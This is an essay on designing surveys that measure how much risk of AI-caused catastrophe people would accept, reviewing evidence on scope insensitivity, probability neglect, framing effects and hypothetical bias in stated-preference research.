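A survey could separate numbing from concern for humanity's survival by offering several groups the same AI benefits but telling each group that the possible catastrophe would kill a different share of the population: 1%, 10%, 80%, 99% or 100%. People who care only about the number of deaths, and count each death equally, should accept about a tenth as much risk at 10% as at 1%, as long as the risk is small. Numb respondents would accept similar risks across most of the range. If they also cared about humanity's survival, they would accept much less risk at 100% than at 99%, or perhaps at 99% than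 at 80% if they doubted that the surviving 1% could recover.

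## Do answers respond to the size of the risk, or to the wording?

Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. If half would also have refused a 0.01% risk, then the 1% figure reflects the researchers' choice of number rather than respondents' preferences. Economists who study how much people would pay to reduce small risks of death have long checked for this problem, usually by offering people safety improvements of different sizes and comparing what they would pay for each.

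### What twice as much safety should be worth

Someone who would pay $500 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 should pay almost $1,000 to lower it by 2 in 10,000. The amount is slightly less than double, partly because each payment leaves the person with less money. People also have less use for money when they are likely to die soon, so they become a little less willing to spend it as their risk falls, which economists call the "dead-anyway effect."

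Hammitt estimated the size of both effects in an essay in an EPA workshop report. For someone with an income of $40,000, an ordinary risk of death and a VSL of $5 million, the larger reduction should be worth at least 1.95 times as much as the smaller one. Willingness to pay (WTP) for small risks should therefore be nearly proportional to the reduction in risk. If it isn't, the VSL depends on which reduction the researcher offers. For example, people who would pay $250 for any reduction have a VSL of $2.5 million if they are offered a reduction of 1 in 10,000, and $25 million if they are offered 1 in 100,000.

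When risks are large, the amount people would pay to remove them grows less than proportionally with the size of the risk, because people have limited money. In the earlier example with log utility, removing a 20% risk of death was worth only 1.6 times as much as removing a 10% risk.

The same test works for the benefits people require in return for a small risk. Suppose someone has 40 years left and cares only about how long they live. The extra years, x, that make up for a risk of death, p, are:

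```
(1 − p) × (40 + x) = 40
x = 40 × p / (1 − p)
```

Someone who doesn't care about future generations would need about five extra months of life to accept a 1% risk, 15 days for a 0.1% risk and a day and a half for a 0.01% risk. Someone who does care about them would require more in each case, but also about a tenth as much for a tenth of the risk.

### How often surveys fail the test

In 1999, Hammitt and John Graham reviewed every contingent valuation study they could find since 1980 that gave respondents a numerical health risk. Only 14 of the 25 studies had information on how willingness to pay varied with the size of the risk reduction. Eight of these dealt with fatal risks. Willingness to pay rose significantly with the size of the reduction in six of the eight, but much less than proportionally in all of them. The six studies of nonfatal risks gave similar results.

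One of the eight was a 1985 British survey in which Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked what people would pay for a safer bus on a trip abroad. On average, people would pay £137 to lower their risk of death by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to lower it by 7 in 100,000. The larger reduction should have been worth about 75% more, but people would pay only 13% more for it. Each respondent valued both reductions and could easily have compared them, yet 42% gave the same sum for each and 8% gave more for the smaller one.

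Some people may not understand the numbers. According to a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), 32% of respondents in a survey by Hammitt and Graham did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. In their questions about air bags, doubling the risk reduction raised willingness to pay by only 23%.

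### Can a picture fix the problem?

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether visual aids make people's answers more responsive to the size of the risk. They recruited Americans by telephone, posted most of them a visual aid, and then interviewed them in a second call. Respondents considered buying a side-impact air bag that would lower their yearly risk of dying in a crash by either 5 or 10 in 100,000.

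One group received a sheet with 25,000 dots. Two other groups received a ladder of risks with familiar dangers marked on it, such as lightning and house fires. One ladder had a linear scale and the other a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the risk by equal amounts. The last group received no picture. Hammitt's essay for EPA gives the median answers of the 1,104 people interviewed:

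| Visual aid | WTP for the smaller reduction | WTP for the larger reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

The dots brought the ratio almost exactly to its theoretical value. The result for the logarithmic ladder was also consistent with proportionality, but the linear ladder's was not. However, each group had fewer than 300 people. Given the standard errors, the true ratio for the dots could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9, and the difference between the dots and no picture is only borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05). So the dots probably help, but a single experiment of this size can't show that they solve the problem.

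In a later survey in Ontario, Maureen Cropper and colleagues showed people a grid of 1,000 squares, let them practise filling in squares to represent the risk of death, and tested whether they had understood. Willingness to pay (WTP) was still not proportional to the reduction in risk, whichever statistical model the researchers used. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) reports, however, that WTP did rise with the size of the reduction in both Canada and the US.

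Using dots to show risk could mislead people in a survey about AI. If each dot stands for a person, colouring 1% of them black suggests that 80 million people will die, whereas a 1% risk of extinction means that everyone might die but probably nobody will. Each dot should therefore stand for a possible future, coloured black if everyone dies in it. Out of 10,000 dots, 100 would be black for a 1% risk, ten for 0.1% and one for 0.01%.

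### Electric shocks and probability neglect

People may also understand a probability perfectly well and still give it little weight. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants to imagine an experiment that might end in a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Others imagined that it might end in a $20 penalty. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, and Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, report the median sums people would pay to avoid taking part:

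| Possible outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

People valued cutting the risk of a shock from 99% to 1% at only $3, but valued cutting it from 1% to zero at $7. If people think about extinction the same way, they would see little difference between a 1% risk and a 10% risk, but a large difference between 1% and zero.

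Sunstein argues that people who feel strong emotions concentrate on how bad an outcome is and give much too little weight to how likely it is, though he doesn't claim that they ignore probability altogether. He expects them to pay more attention to probability when they can see the downsides of neglecting it. For example, people who fly often are less willing to put up with long waits and high costs to prevent a very unlikely crash. An AI survey that describes the benefits in detail might therefore get more careful answers than one that mentions only the danger.

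Sunstein and Zeckhauser tested the argument by asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. At Harvard, students who read a plain description would pay $241 on average to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. Students who read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful would pay an average of $250 and $211 to remove the same risks. The vivid wording almost eliminated the effect of the tenfold difference in risk, but the groups whose sizes were reported had only 13 to 19 students each.

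Anger may also make people less sensitive to the size of a risk. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people responded the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million when the source was nuclear waste, but not when it was radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. AI is more like nuclear waste than radon, since companies create the risk and everyone else has to bear it.

However, the evidence for the role of emotion is weaker than these results suggest. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a large project called Many Labs 2 failed to reproduce another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's findings, that emotionally attractive outcomes gain appeal when they are uncertain. The replication found a small effect in the opposite direction. It did not test how much people would pay to avoid shocks.

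People can be insensitive to small probabilities even without strong emotions. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. In another study, people paid almost nothing to insure against risks below a certain level and far too much above it, as if everything were either safe or unsafe. Ignoring differences in probability can therefore make a population look reckless or cautious, because some people who accept a 1% risk from AI may be treating it as zero, while some who refuse may be treating it as a real possibility of unspecified size.

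### Is it neglect or overweighting?

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between risks, predicts something different. It holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which helps to explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight, w, that people give to a loss with probability p:

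```
w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)
```

If δ is 1, people weight every probability correctly. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a δ of 0.69 from students' choices between lotteries, which gives these weights:

| Stated risk | Weight | Weight ÷ stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |

People who overweight small risks in this way still distinguish between them. Each time the risk falls to a tenth of its previous size, the weight they give it falls to between a quarter and a fifth of its previous value. If they neglected the size of the risk completely, the weight would be the same in every row.

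The formula fits the answers about the $20 penalty quite well. If people paid in proportion to the weights, they would pay about $0.80 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $19 to avoid a 99% chance, close to the actual $1 and $18. But by the same formula, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should pay only about $0.40 to avoid a 1% chance, not the actual $7. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that nothing in prospect theory suggests the weights should change so much with the kind of outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee explain the difference by arguing that emotional outcomes make the weighting curve more extreme, with sharp changes near 0% and 100% and little change in between.

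Neglect of the size of the risk could explain the Australian refusals on its own, but overweighting could explain them only together with something else. In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, a person should accept a risk of up to 8.6% for 20 extra years of life. Someone who overweights small risks would treat a stated risk of 3.3% as if it were 8.6%, which lowers the threshold to 3.3%. Half of the Australians refused a risk of 1%, well below that threshold.

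Researchers also have to decide whether to correct for overweighting. They should leave it in if they want to predict how people would vote on AI, because it would affect those votes too. They have more reason to correct for it if they want to know which risks would be worth taking by people's own standards. If people ignore the size of the risk completely, their answers can't be used for either purpose, because the answers have no consistent relation to the stated risk.

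### Birds, lives and scope

Scope insensitivity is insensitivity to the size of an outcome, rather than to its probability. In the best-known example, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil-polluted ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

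People may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and paid to relieve the feeling it gave them, or to express support for protecting nature in general. But the survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Respondents who cared about the survival of the population, rather than about each bird, could reasonably have considered all three losses minor.

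The economist Richard Carson defended contingent valuation against such examples. In a 1997 review of more than 30 surveys that offered different amounts of a good to different people, he found that most produced higher values for larger amounts. He attributed many of the failures to poor design, such as vague descriptions or hurried interviews in shopping malls.

Carson's defence shows that people usually respond to scope, but not that they respond enough. For wildlife and wilderness, Hammitt sees no clear answer to how much more people should pay for a larger improvement, since the thousandth lake may matter less than the first. Theory does give an answer for small risks of death. In the surveys that Hammitt and Graham reviewed, the extra amount people would pay for a larger reduction in risk was less than theory requires, even when it was significant.

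The study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggests that people also judge lives saved as a share of those in danger. Participants decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, although a life saved is presumably worth the same in both cases. Judging by share would favour caution about AI, because extinction would kill all of humanity, while the 62 million people who die each year are less than 1% of it.

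### How the wording can change the answer

The questions about pausing AI showed that small changes in wording can matter, and the same is true when the risk is explicit. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told participants that a disease would kill 600 people. When they described the options by how many people would be saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Only 22% preferred the certain option when they described the same outcomes by how many people would die, which made it 400 certain deaths.

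A survey about AI could produce the same reversal. If it describes life without AI as eight billion people keeping what they have, the safe option will look attractive. If it describes life without AI as the certain death of everyone now alive, as Bostrom does, more people may want to gamble. Both descriptions are true, so researchers can't choose between them on accuracy. They can give each one to half of the sample and report how far the answers differ.

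People also tend to judge harm they cause more severely than harm they allow. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that could also kill some of them. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. Developing AI resembles giving the vaccine, and forgoing it resembles leaving children exposed to the disease. Some philosophers consider the distinction between causing and allowing harm morally important, so refusing on these grounds isn't necessarily a mistake.

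Answers can also depend on how many options people see. Hsee found that people who saw only one second-hand dictionary paid attention to its torn cover, which anyone can judge, but those who saw two side by side would pay more for the torn one because it had twice as many entries. A probability is like the number of entries, since few people know whether 0.1% is a lot until they see another figure. The Australian question about delay put 5% next to 0.5%, which made the improvement obvious, but the question about accepting a 1% risk apparently gave no second figure for comparison.

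Researchers could compare the risk with a familiar one, but their choice of comparison may then determine the answer. By Noetel's figure for aviation, a 1% risk of death equals the risk of 300,000 flights. It also equals the risk of dying that an American aged 25 to 54 ordinarily faces in less than four years, at about 28 in 10,000 a year. A ladder showing many familiar risks is fairer than either comparison alone.

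The period over which a risk is stated can change how large it seems. Sunstein mentions a study in which researchers told people that the chance of dying on a car trip was 0.00000025, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to 1%. A 1% risk of extinction over a century is about the same as 0.01% a year, but respondents may react differently to the two figures or not distinguish them at all.

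### Do warnings about extinction change people's minds?

Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three experiments that Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and colleagues ran with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI is already causing.

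Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more. Since a few headlines can change how concerned people are, respondents to a risk-tolerance survey may be more worried in a week of alarming news than they would have been a month earlier. But the experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether the headlines made catastrophe seem more likely or made people less willing to risk it. Researchers could find out by showing the headlines to only some respondents and then offering everyone AI at the same stated risk.

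*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, 1,063 Americans saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, below those about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about catastrophe.

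Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. A weak response to a message about extinction doesn't mean people would accept the risk, since they may find the message implausible or doubt that a petition would help. Each theme's score is also an average of only three messages, so one message can change it a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist.

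They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, though ranking messages can't test either explanation. If most people do feel little about extinction by AI, Sunstein's account of strong emotions may apply to fewer respondents than one would expect. Those who feel little could still respond the same way to a 1% risk as to a 0.01% risk, but the reason would be that the numbers mean little to them rather than that fear overwhelms them.

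### A test for AI surveys

A respondent might refuse a risk of extinction whether it was 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. A researcher who offered only the 1% risk would record this person's threshold as below 1%, while one who offered only the 0.01% risk would record it as below 0.01%. These limits correspond to 80 million and 800,000 expected deaths. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the question, since the respondent's preferences are the same in both cases.

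Asking the same person about all three risks doesn't fully solve this. Many people will notice that the risk is falling and feel that they ought to say yes at some point, even if they have no idea where. It is better to show each person one offer, chosen at random, and compare the groups. The offers should vary the benefit as well as the risk. Suppose that everyone would get either 20 or two extra years of life, and that these shares of respondents accept:

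| Benefit | No risk | 0.01% risk | 0.1% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 97% | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| 2 extra years | 95% | 33% | 31% | 30% |

Many respondents must be reacting to the size of the benefit but not to the size of the risk. Two extra years should be worth at least a tenth as much as 20, so nearly everyone who would accept a 1% risk for 20 extra years should also accept a 0.1% risk for two. Yet 50% accept the first offer and only 31% accept the second, although almost everyone would take two extra years if there were no risk. The 20-year figures alone might mean that almost half of the population would refuse to gamble with humanity at any odds, while the rest would accept a risk above 1%, but the two-year figures make that explanation much less plausible.

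Respondents who mix the stated risk with their own beliefs could produce a similar pattern. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and averages that with the stated figure would treat a stated 1% as 5.5% and a stated 0.01% as 5.005%. Their answers could barely change even if they were sensitive to the risk they had in mind. Viscusi proposed this kind of explanation for the failures in ordinary safety surveys, and asking respondents afterward what risk they had in mind would test it.

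Researchers need about 390 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two of them, or roughly 3,100 people for all eight offers. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many. Researchers could also give half of each group the sheet of 10,000 possible futures, but comparing the two halves reliably would require a larger sample. If people distinguished between the risks only when they had the sheet, the similar answers without it would reflect trouble with small numbers. If people treated 1% and 0.01% alike even with the sheet, researchers could report how many refuse a small risk of extinction, but not what their thresholds are.

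## Would people answer differently if the answer had consequences?

People who tell a researcher that they would pay $500 a year for AI inspections don't actually have to pay it. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. To measure it, they typically ask some people what they would pay for an item, sell the same item to others for real money, and compare the amounts.

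### How large is the bias?

In 2001, the economists John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 such studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, used stricter rules. It kept only the 28 of 59 studies that asked the real and hypothetical questions in the same way and reported what people would pay in money. The average stated sum was 2.6 times the real one, but the median ratio was only 1.35. The ratio averaged 10.3 in ten of the 83 comparisons and 1.54 in the other 73, and Murphy and colleagues could find no pattern that explained the extreme cases.

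A later review, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 comparisons from 87 studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of two.

Almost all this evidence comes from cheap goods. The stated sums in Murphy and colleagues' data ranged from 8 cents to $301, with a median of $7.18. To test a question with real payments, a researcher has to hand over the good and collect the money, which is easy with strawberries, baseball cards or an electric juicer. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* found 77 studies of consumer goods alone. For public goods, the real payment has often been a donation.

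The results therefore can't tell us how far people would overstate what they would pay to avoid extinction. Murphy and colleagues fitted this equation to their data:

```
ln(real) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × ln(stated)²
```

For a stated sum of $26.55, it predicts a real payment of $10.24. For $100,000, the sum Jones calculated for avoiding a 1% risk of death, it predicts about $170,000, which would mean people pay far more than they said they would. This absurd result arises because $100,000 is hundreds of times larger than any sum in the data. Questions about AI are also unfamiliar, and *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that familiarity with the task helps explain the size of the bias.

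### When is the truth the best answer?

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that economists should have been asking whether a survey is consequential, meaning that respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might affect it. They had developed the argument with Mark Machina in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000).

Suppose that the more people support AI inspections in a survey, the more likely the government is to introduce them and charge everyone $300 a year. Someone who values the inspections at $400 a year would be $100 better off with them. If saying yes raises the chance of inspections by one in a million, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to that person, which is tiny but still a reason to say yes. Someone who values the inspections at $200 would be $100 worse off and should say no. If the answers have no effect, neither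 person gains or loses anything by how they answer. They may still tell the truth, but economic theory doesn't predict that they will.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, list four conditions that together make the truth the best answer:

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Respondents care about the outcome | Every answer is equally good for them |
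| The authority can make people pay | People say yes to get a programme started, then leave others to pay |
| The question is a yes/no vote on a single proposal | People reject an offer they like in the hope of a better one |
| More yes votes make the proposal more likely | A yes may not help someone who wants the proposal |

Donations fail the second condition. A person who wants a charity to fund AI safety research has an incentive to promise a large gift in a survey, so that the charity will start, and then to give little or nothing. What the research is worth to them lies somewhere between the promise and the donation. New consumer products have a similar problem, because saying "I would buy it" may bring the product to the shops without committing anyone to buy it. Carson and Groves's theory therefore predicts overstatement in surveys about donations and new products, which supply much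 of the evidence on hypothetical bias.

School budget votes in parts of the US fail the third condition. If voters reject a proposed budget, the school board can propose only a smaller one. A voter who prefers the first proposal to nothing may still vote against it to get the smaller one.

A question about accepting a 1% risk from AI could fail in the same way. If respondents expect a later offer at 0.1%, they may refuse a risk they would have accepted as a final offer. The question does meet the second condition, since nobody could opt out of the risk.

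### Tactical answers to other questions

Open-ended questions give people more opportunities to answer strategically. Suppose respondents expect the inspections to cost each of them $300, and the survey asks for the most they would pay. Someone who values the inspections at $200 should answer $0, because any higher figure strengthens the case for a programme that would leave them worse off. Someone who values them at $800 should give a huge figure if they think the government will add up the answers. If they think it will only count how many people would pay at least $300, and might charge more to those who offer more, they should say $300. Neither person has a reason to give their true value. Carson, Groves and Machina think this helps explain why open-ended surveys get so many zeros.

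By the same logic, asking people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept is risky. Suppose respondents believe the true risk is 2% and think a high average answer would encourage governments to let AI companies continue. Someone with a threshold of 1% should then answer 0%, and someone with a threshold of 5% might answer 50%. The answers would show who is for AI and who is against it, but not their thresholds. Probably few people work this out deliberately, but many might exaggerate to make a point.

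Asking a second yes/no question at a different price makes the second answer less reliable, because respondents learn something from the new price. Someone who values the inspections at $400 should say yes to $300, but may then refuse $350 because the government evidently could provide them for $300. Someone who values them at $240 will refuse $300, and may also refuse $200, either to hold out for a lower price or because they expect the final bill to be $250, halfway between the two. Estimates that use both answers therefore tend to be lower than estimates from the first answer alone.

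Asking the same person about a 1% risk, then 0.1%, then 0.01% has this weakness too. The first answer is the better measure of the person's threshold, though the later ones can help explain a refusal.

### Do answers match real payments and votes?

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in Quebec by asking local people to vote on projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. Three groups faced real payments, under different rules for deciding which project would go ahead. The rule was clear to one group, harder to follow for another and unknown to the last. A fourth group paid nothing and learned only that policymakers would see the results.

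Willingness to pay was statistically the same in the three groups with real payments, but different in the fourth group, which had no real payments. That difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at members of the fourth group who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

This is encouraging, but those beliefs weren't randomly assigned. People who think policymakers listen may also trust the government more or care more about trees. Leaving out the doubters also shrinks the sample, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

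In theory, even a tiny chance of influencing the outcome should be enough to make people answer truthfully. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, describe an experiment in which the share of people voting yes did not depend on how likely the vote was to be binding, as long as the chance was above zero. When it was zero, the answers overstated support. But in an earlier experiment by Ronald Cummings and Laura Osborne-Taylor, willingness to pay fell as the chance of a binding vote rose from zero to one. Carson, Groves and Machina attribute this to the use of voluntary contributions, which tempt people to promise too much. They may be right, but it is unclear whether one person in a national survey has enough influence to have a reason to answer truthfully.

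People also make mistakes when an honest answer would serve them best. Carson and Groves cite an experiment in which researchers told participants what a good was worth to them, so the researchers knew the right answer. Only about half of participants gave it, while 41% answered too low and 12% too high.

Real votes are a better comparison than purchases because, like decisions about AI, they affect everyone. A few studies have compared surveys with binding referendums on the same question and found similar results. Polls shortly before an election are usually accurate too, but by then voters have heard both campaigns. Support for a ballot measure usually falls as its opponents start to make their case. Most people answering a survey about AI risk have heard no such campaign, so their answers might change before a real vote.

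Some Swiss municipalities once held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) compared those votes with survey experiments in which Swiss respondents judged invented applicants who differed in features such as origin and education. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the estimated effect of each feature was, on average, within two percentage points of its effect in the real votes.

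This supports using the conjoint experiments described earlier to estimate how many extra years of life would compensate people for a given increase in risk. It gives weaker support to estimates of the share of people who would accept AI at all. Vossler and colleagues note that surveys in earlier research tended to get such trade-offs about right but total willingness to pay wrong.

### Do reminders, warnings and oaths help?

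Researchers have tried several ways to make people answer as if the choice were real. Murphy and colleagues looked at nine studies that reported results with and without a correction of this kind. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 2.66 without correction and 1.18 with it. These figures combine different methods, so they don't show how well any single method works.

The mildest method is a budget reminder, in which researchers ask people to think about what else they need the money for. A stronger one is a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people often say yes in surveys and then don't pay. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that these scripts work better when the survey is about public goods, when they are paired with a budget reminder, and when the bias is large to begin with.

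Carson and Groves object that a lower answer isn't necessarily a more truthful one. Respondents who hear that others failed to pay may suspect that the programme was disappointing, or that other people will avoid paying again. Carson and Groves prefer a gentler script that only asks people to check that they could afford the payment. In a survey about AI, a researcher also can't honestly warn people that they tend to overstate the risk they would accept, or understate it, unless the researcher knows which is true.

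Another method is to ask people how sure they are and count an unsure yes as a no. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a review of 131 studies, found that these certainty questions, cheap talk and efforts to make surveys consequential all reduced the bias. But asking about certainty can create doubts. Carson and Groves mention an experiment in which such questions made participants appear unsure when they had no reason to be.

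Counting unsure answers as a no makes sense for payments, where most studies find that people say yes too often. It is harder to justify for risk. Suppose 50 out of 100 people accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and 50 refuse, but 15 of those who accept and 20 of those who refuse are unsure. The acceptance rate is 35% if the unsure acceptances count as refusals, and 70% if the unsure refusals count as acceptances instead. A researcher should report both figures.

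Some researchers ask participants to take an oath. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues had participants swear on their honour to answer honestly before an auction. When the auction was about protecting dolphins, people under oath were more attentive to the limits of their budget. An oath may stop people from exaggerating, but it can't help them answer if they don't know how much risk they would accept.

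*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017), by Robert Johnston and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a common standard. It recommends a payment method that is realistic, credible, familiar and binding on everyone, and question formats that give people a reason to answer truthfully. A tax to fund AI inspections could meet this standard. A 1% chance of extinction would be binding on everyone, but it is unfamiliar, and no authority could credibly offer exactly that risk in return for 20 extra years of life.

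### How could a question about AI have real consequences?

Researchers can't expose people to a real 1% chance of extinction to see whether they consent, but they can ask about laws that would determine how much risk AI companies may take. For example, if a government were considering a ban on AI systems whose risk of catastrophe, according to independent assessors, is above a fixed limit, a survey could ask whether the limit should be 1% or 5%. The two laws would differ only in how they treat systems with a risk between those figures. People whose highest acceptable risk is below 1% should therefore choose the stricter law, people whose highest acceptable risk is above 5% should choose the looser one, and those in between could choose either. Asking separate groups about other pairs of limits would give a narrower range for the risk people accept.

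Respondents would still have to believe that the survey mattered. An Australian may reasonably doubt that a university's questionnaire will change what a company in California builds. People would have more reason to take the survey seriously if a parliamentary committee had commissioned it while drafting a law. Researchers could also tell a random half of respondents, truthfully, that legislators will receive the results, then ask everyone how much influence they expect their answers to have. If the informed half expected more influence but accepted similar risks to the other half, the lack of consequences would be less of a worry.

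Real donations are easier to arrange. A researcher could give each participant $50 to keep or donate to AI safety research. Because people can leave donating to others, a gift of $10 shows only that the research is worth at least about that much to them, assuming they don't give just to feel good. A better design would make participants give away the whole $50, either to safety research or to a project that uses AI to develop medicines, so they would gain nothing by holding back. Their choices would show which cause they prefer, but not what chance of catastrophe they would accept for better medicine.

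An advisory referendum has higher stakes. Norway's vote on joining the European Union was advisory, but observers expected a clear majority to settle the matter. According to Carson, Groves and Machina, such a vote gives people the same reason to be truthful as a binding one, as long as a larger majority makes the government more likely to act. A government could therefore ask a whole country to choose between two risk limits, but the result would cover only that pair, while a survey can test many.

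Votes on more ordinary AI measures would have real consequences but be harder to interpret. A single measure might cover chatbots for children, lost jobs and dangerous systems, so someone could vote yes without ever having thought about extinction. Such votes may be most useful for checking surveys. Researchers could survey people shortly before the vote, using the ballot's wording, and compare the answers with the result. If they matched, surveys about risk limits would be more believable, though still unproven for a choice as extreme as whether to risk extinction.

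### Which way does the bias run?

People probably overstate what they would pay to avoid a risk. If everyone overstated by a factor of two, people who say they would pay $1,200 for Shulman and Thornley's package of protections would pay $600. A researcher would have to count those who say yes to $2,400 to find out how many would pay $1,200. The factor of two comes from small purchases and donations, so it is only a rough guide.

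It is less clear which way hypothetical questions bias answers about accepting a risk. They make it easy to give up things that one won't really lose. This could make people look too tolerant of a 1% risk, because they don't actually give up any safety by accepting it, or too cautious, because they don't actually lose 20 years of life by refusing it.

Holt and Laury's lottery experiments are some evidence that hypothetical questions make people look more tolerant of risk than they are. Larger prizes made participants more cautious when the prizes were real, but had hardly any effect when they were imaginary. People may likewise accept a higher risk of catastrophe in a hypothetical question than they would if their answer had consequences.

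Surveys that ask how much compensation people would require are more relevant to accepting a loss than surveys that ask how much people would pay. List and Gallet found a larger bias in the compensation surveys, but Murphy and colleagues traced the difference to two extreme results from a single study. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) reviewed 86 comparisons from 21 studies, most of which had no bias or less than is usual in surveys about paying. They also offered people money for a container of honey, and found no significant difference between real and hypothetical answers.

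On balance, people probably overstate the risk they would accept, if only slightly. This conclusion is weak because it relies mainly on lotteries with prizes of a few hundred dollars, in which nobody could lose more than a prize. If it is right, fewer Australians would take a real 1% risk on the terms they were offered than said they would, which means fewer than half. But a real offer would also come with real extra years of life, and some who refused might then reconsider.

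## How can belief about the danger be separated from willingness to run it?

Suppose Anna believes that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, and would accept a 10% chance in exchange for its benefits. Ben believes the chance is 1% and would accept 0.1%. Both want a pause because each sees more risk than they would accept, but Anna would accept a hundred times as much risk as Ben.

Anna and Ben would give the same answer in a poll about a pause, but they could disagree if the facts changed. If new safety tests convinced everyone that the risk was 0.5%, Anna would want to go ahead and Ben would still refuse. Carla believes the risk is 0.05% and would accept 0.1%, so she already wants to go ahead, although her threshold is no higher than Ben's. A supporter of AI can therefore be far less tolerant of risk than an opponent such as Anna.

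A yes or no answer shows only whether the risk a person believes in is above the highest risk they would accept. If both were ten times lower for everyone, every answer would stay the same, so polling more people doesn't separate them. Researchers need to know more about the risk each person has in mind. They can tell respondents what the risk is, ask them what they think it is, or tell different respondents different figures.

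### Telling respondents the risk

If Anna and Ben both believe a stated risk of 1%, Anna will agree to go ahead and Ben will refuse, which correctly shows that she is more willing to run that risk. But they may not believe the figure.

*Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009) describes how people can respond when a survey contradicts their beliefs. Some adopt the survey's information, and some reject the whole scenario, often with a protest response. Others go along with the scenario but silently replace the part they find implausible, which the paper calls scenario adjustment. For example, a survey might offer a man a programme that starts lowering his risk of heart disease at age 70. If the men in his family tend to get heart disease at 50, he may answer as though the benefits started then.

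Researchers can easily miss this, because someone who adjusts the scenario gives a perfectly normal answer. Suppose that Anna and Ben act on a weighted average of the stated risk and their own belief. The highest stated risk each would accept is then:

| Weight on the stated risk | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 7.5% | Refuses whatever the stated risk |
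| 50% | Refuses any stated risk above zero | Refuses whatever the stated risk |

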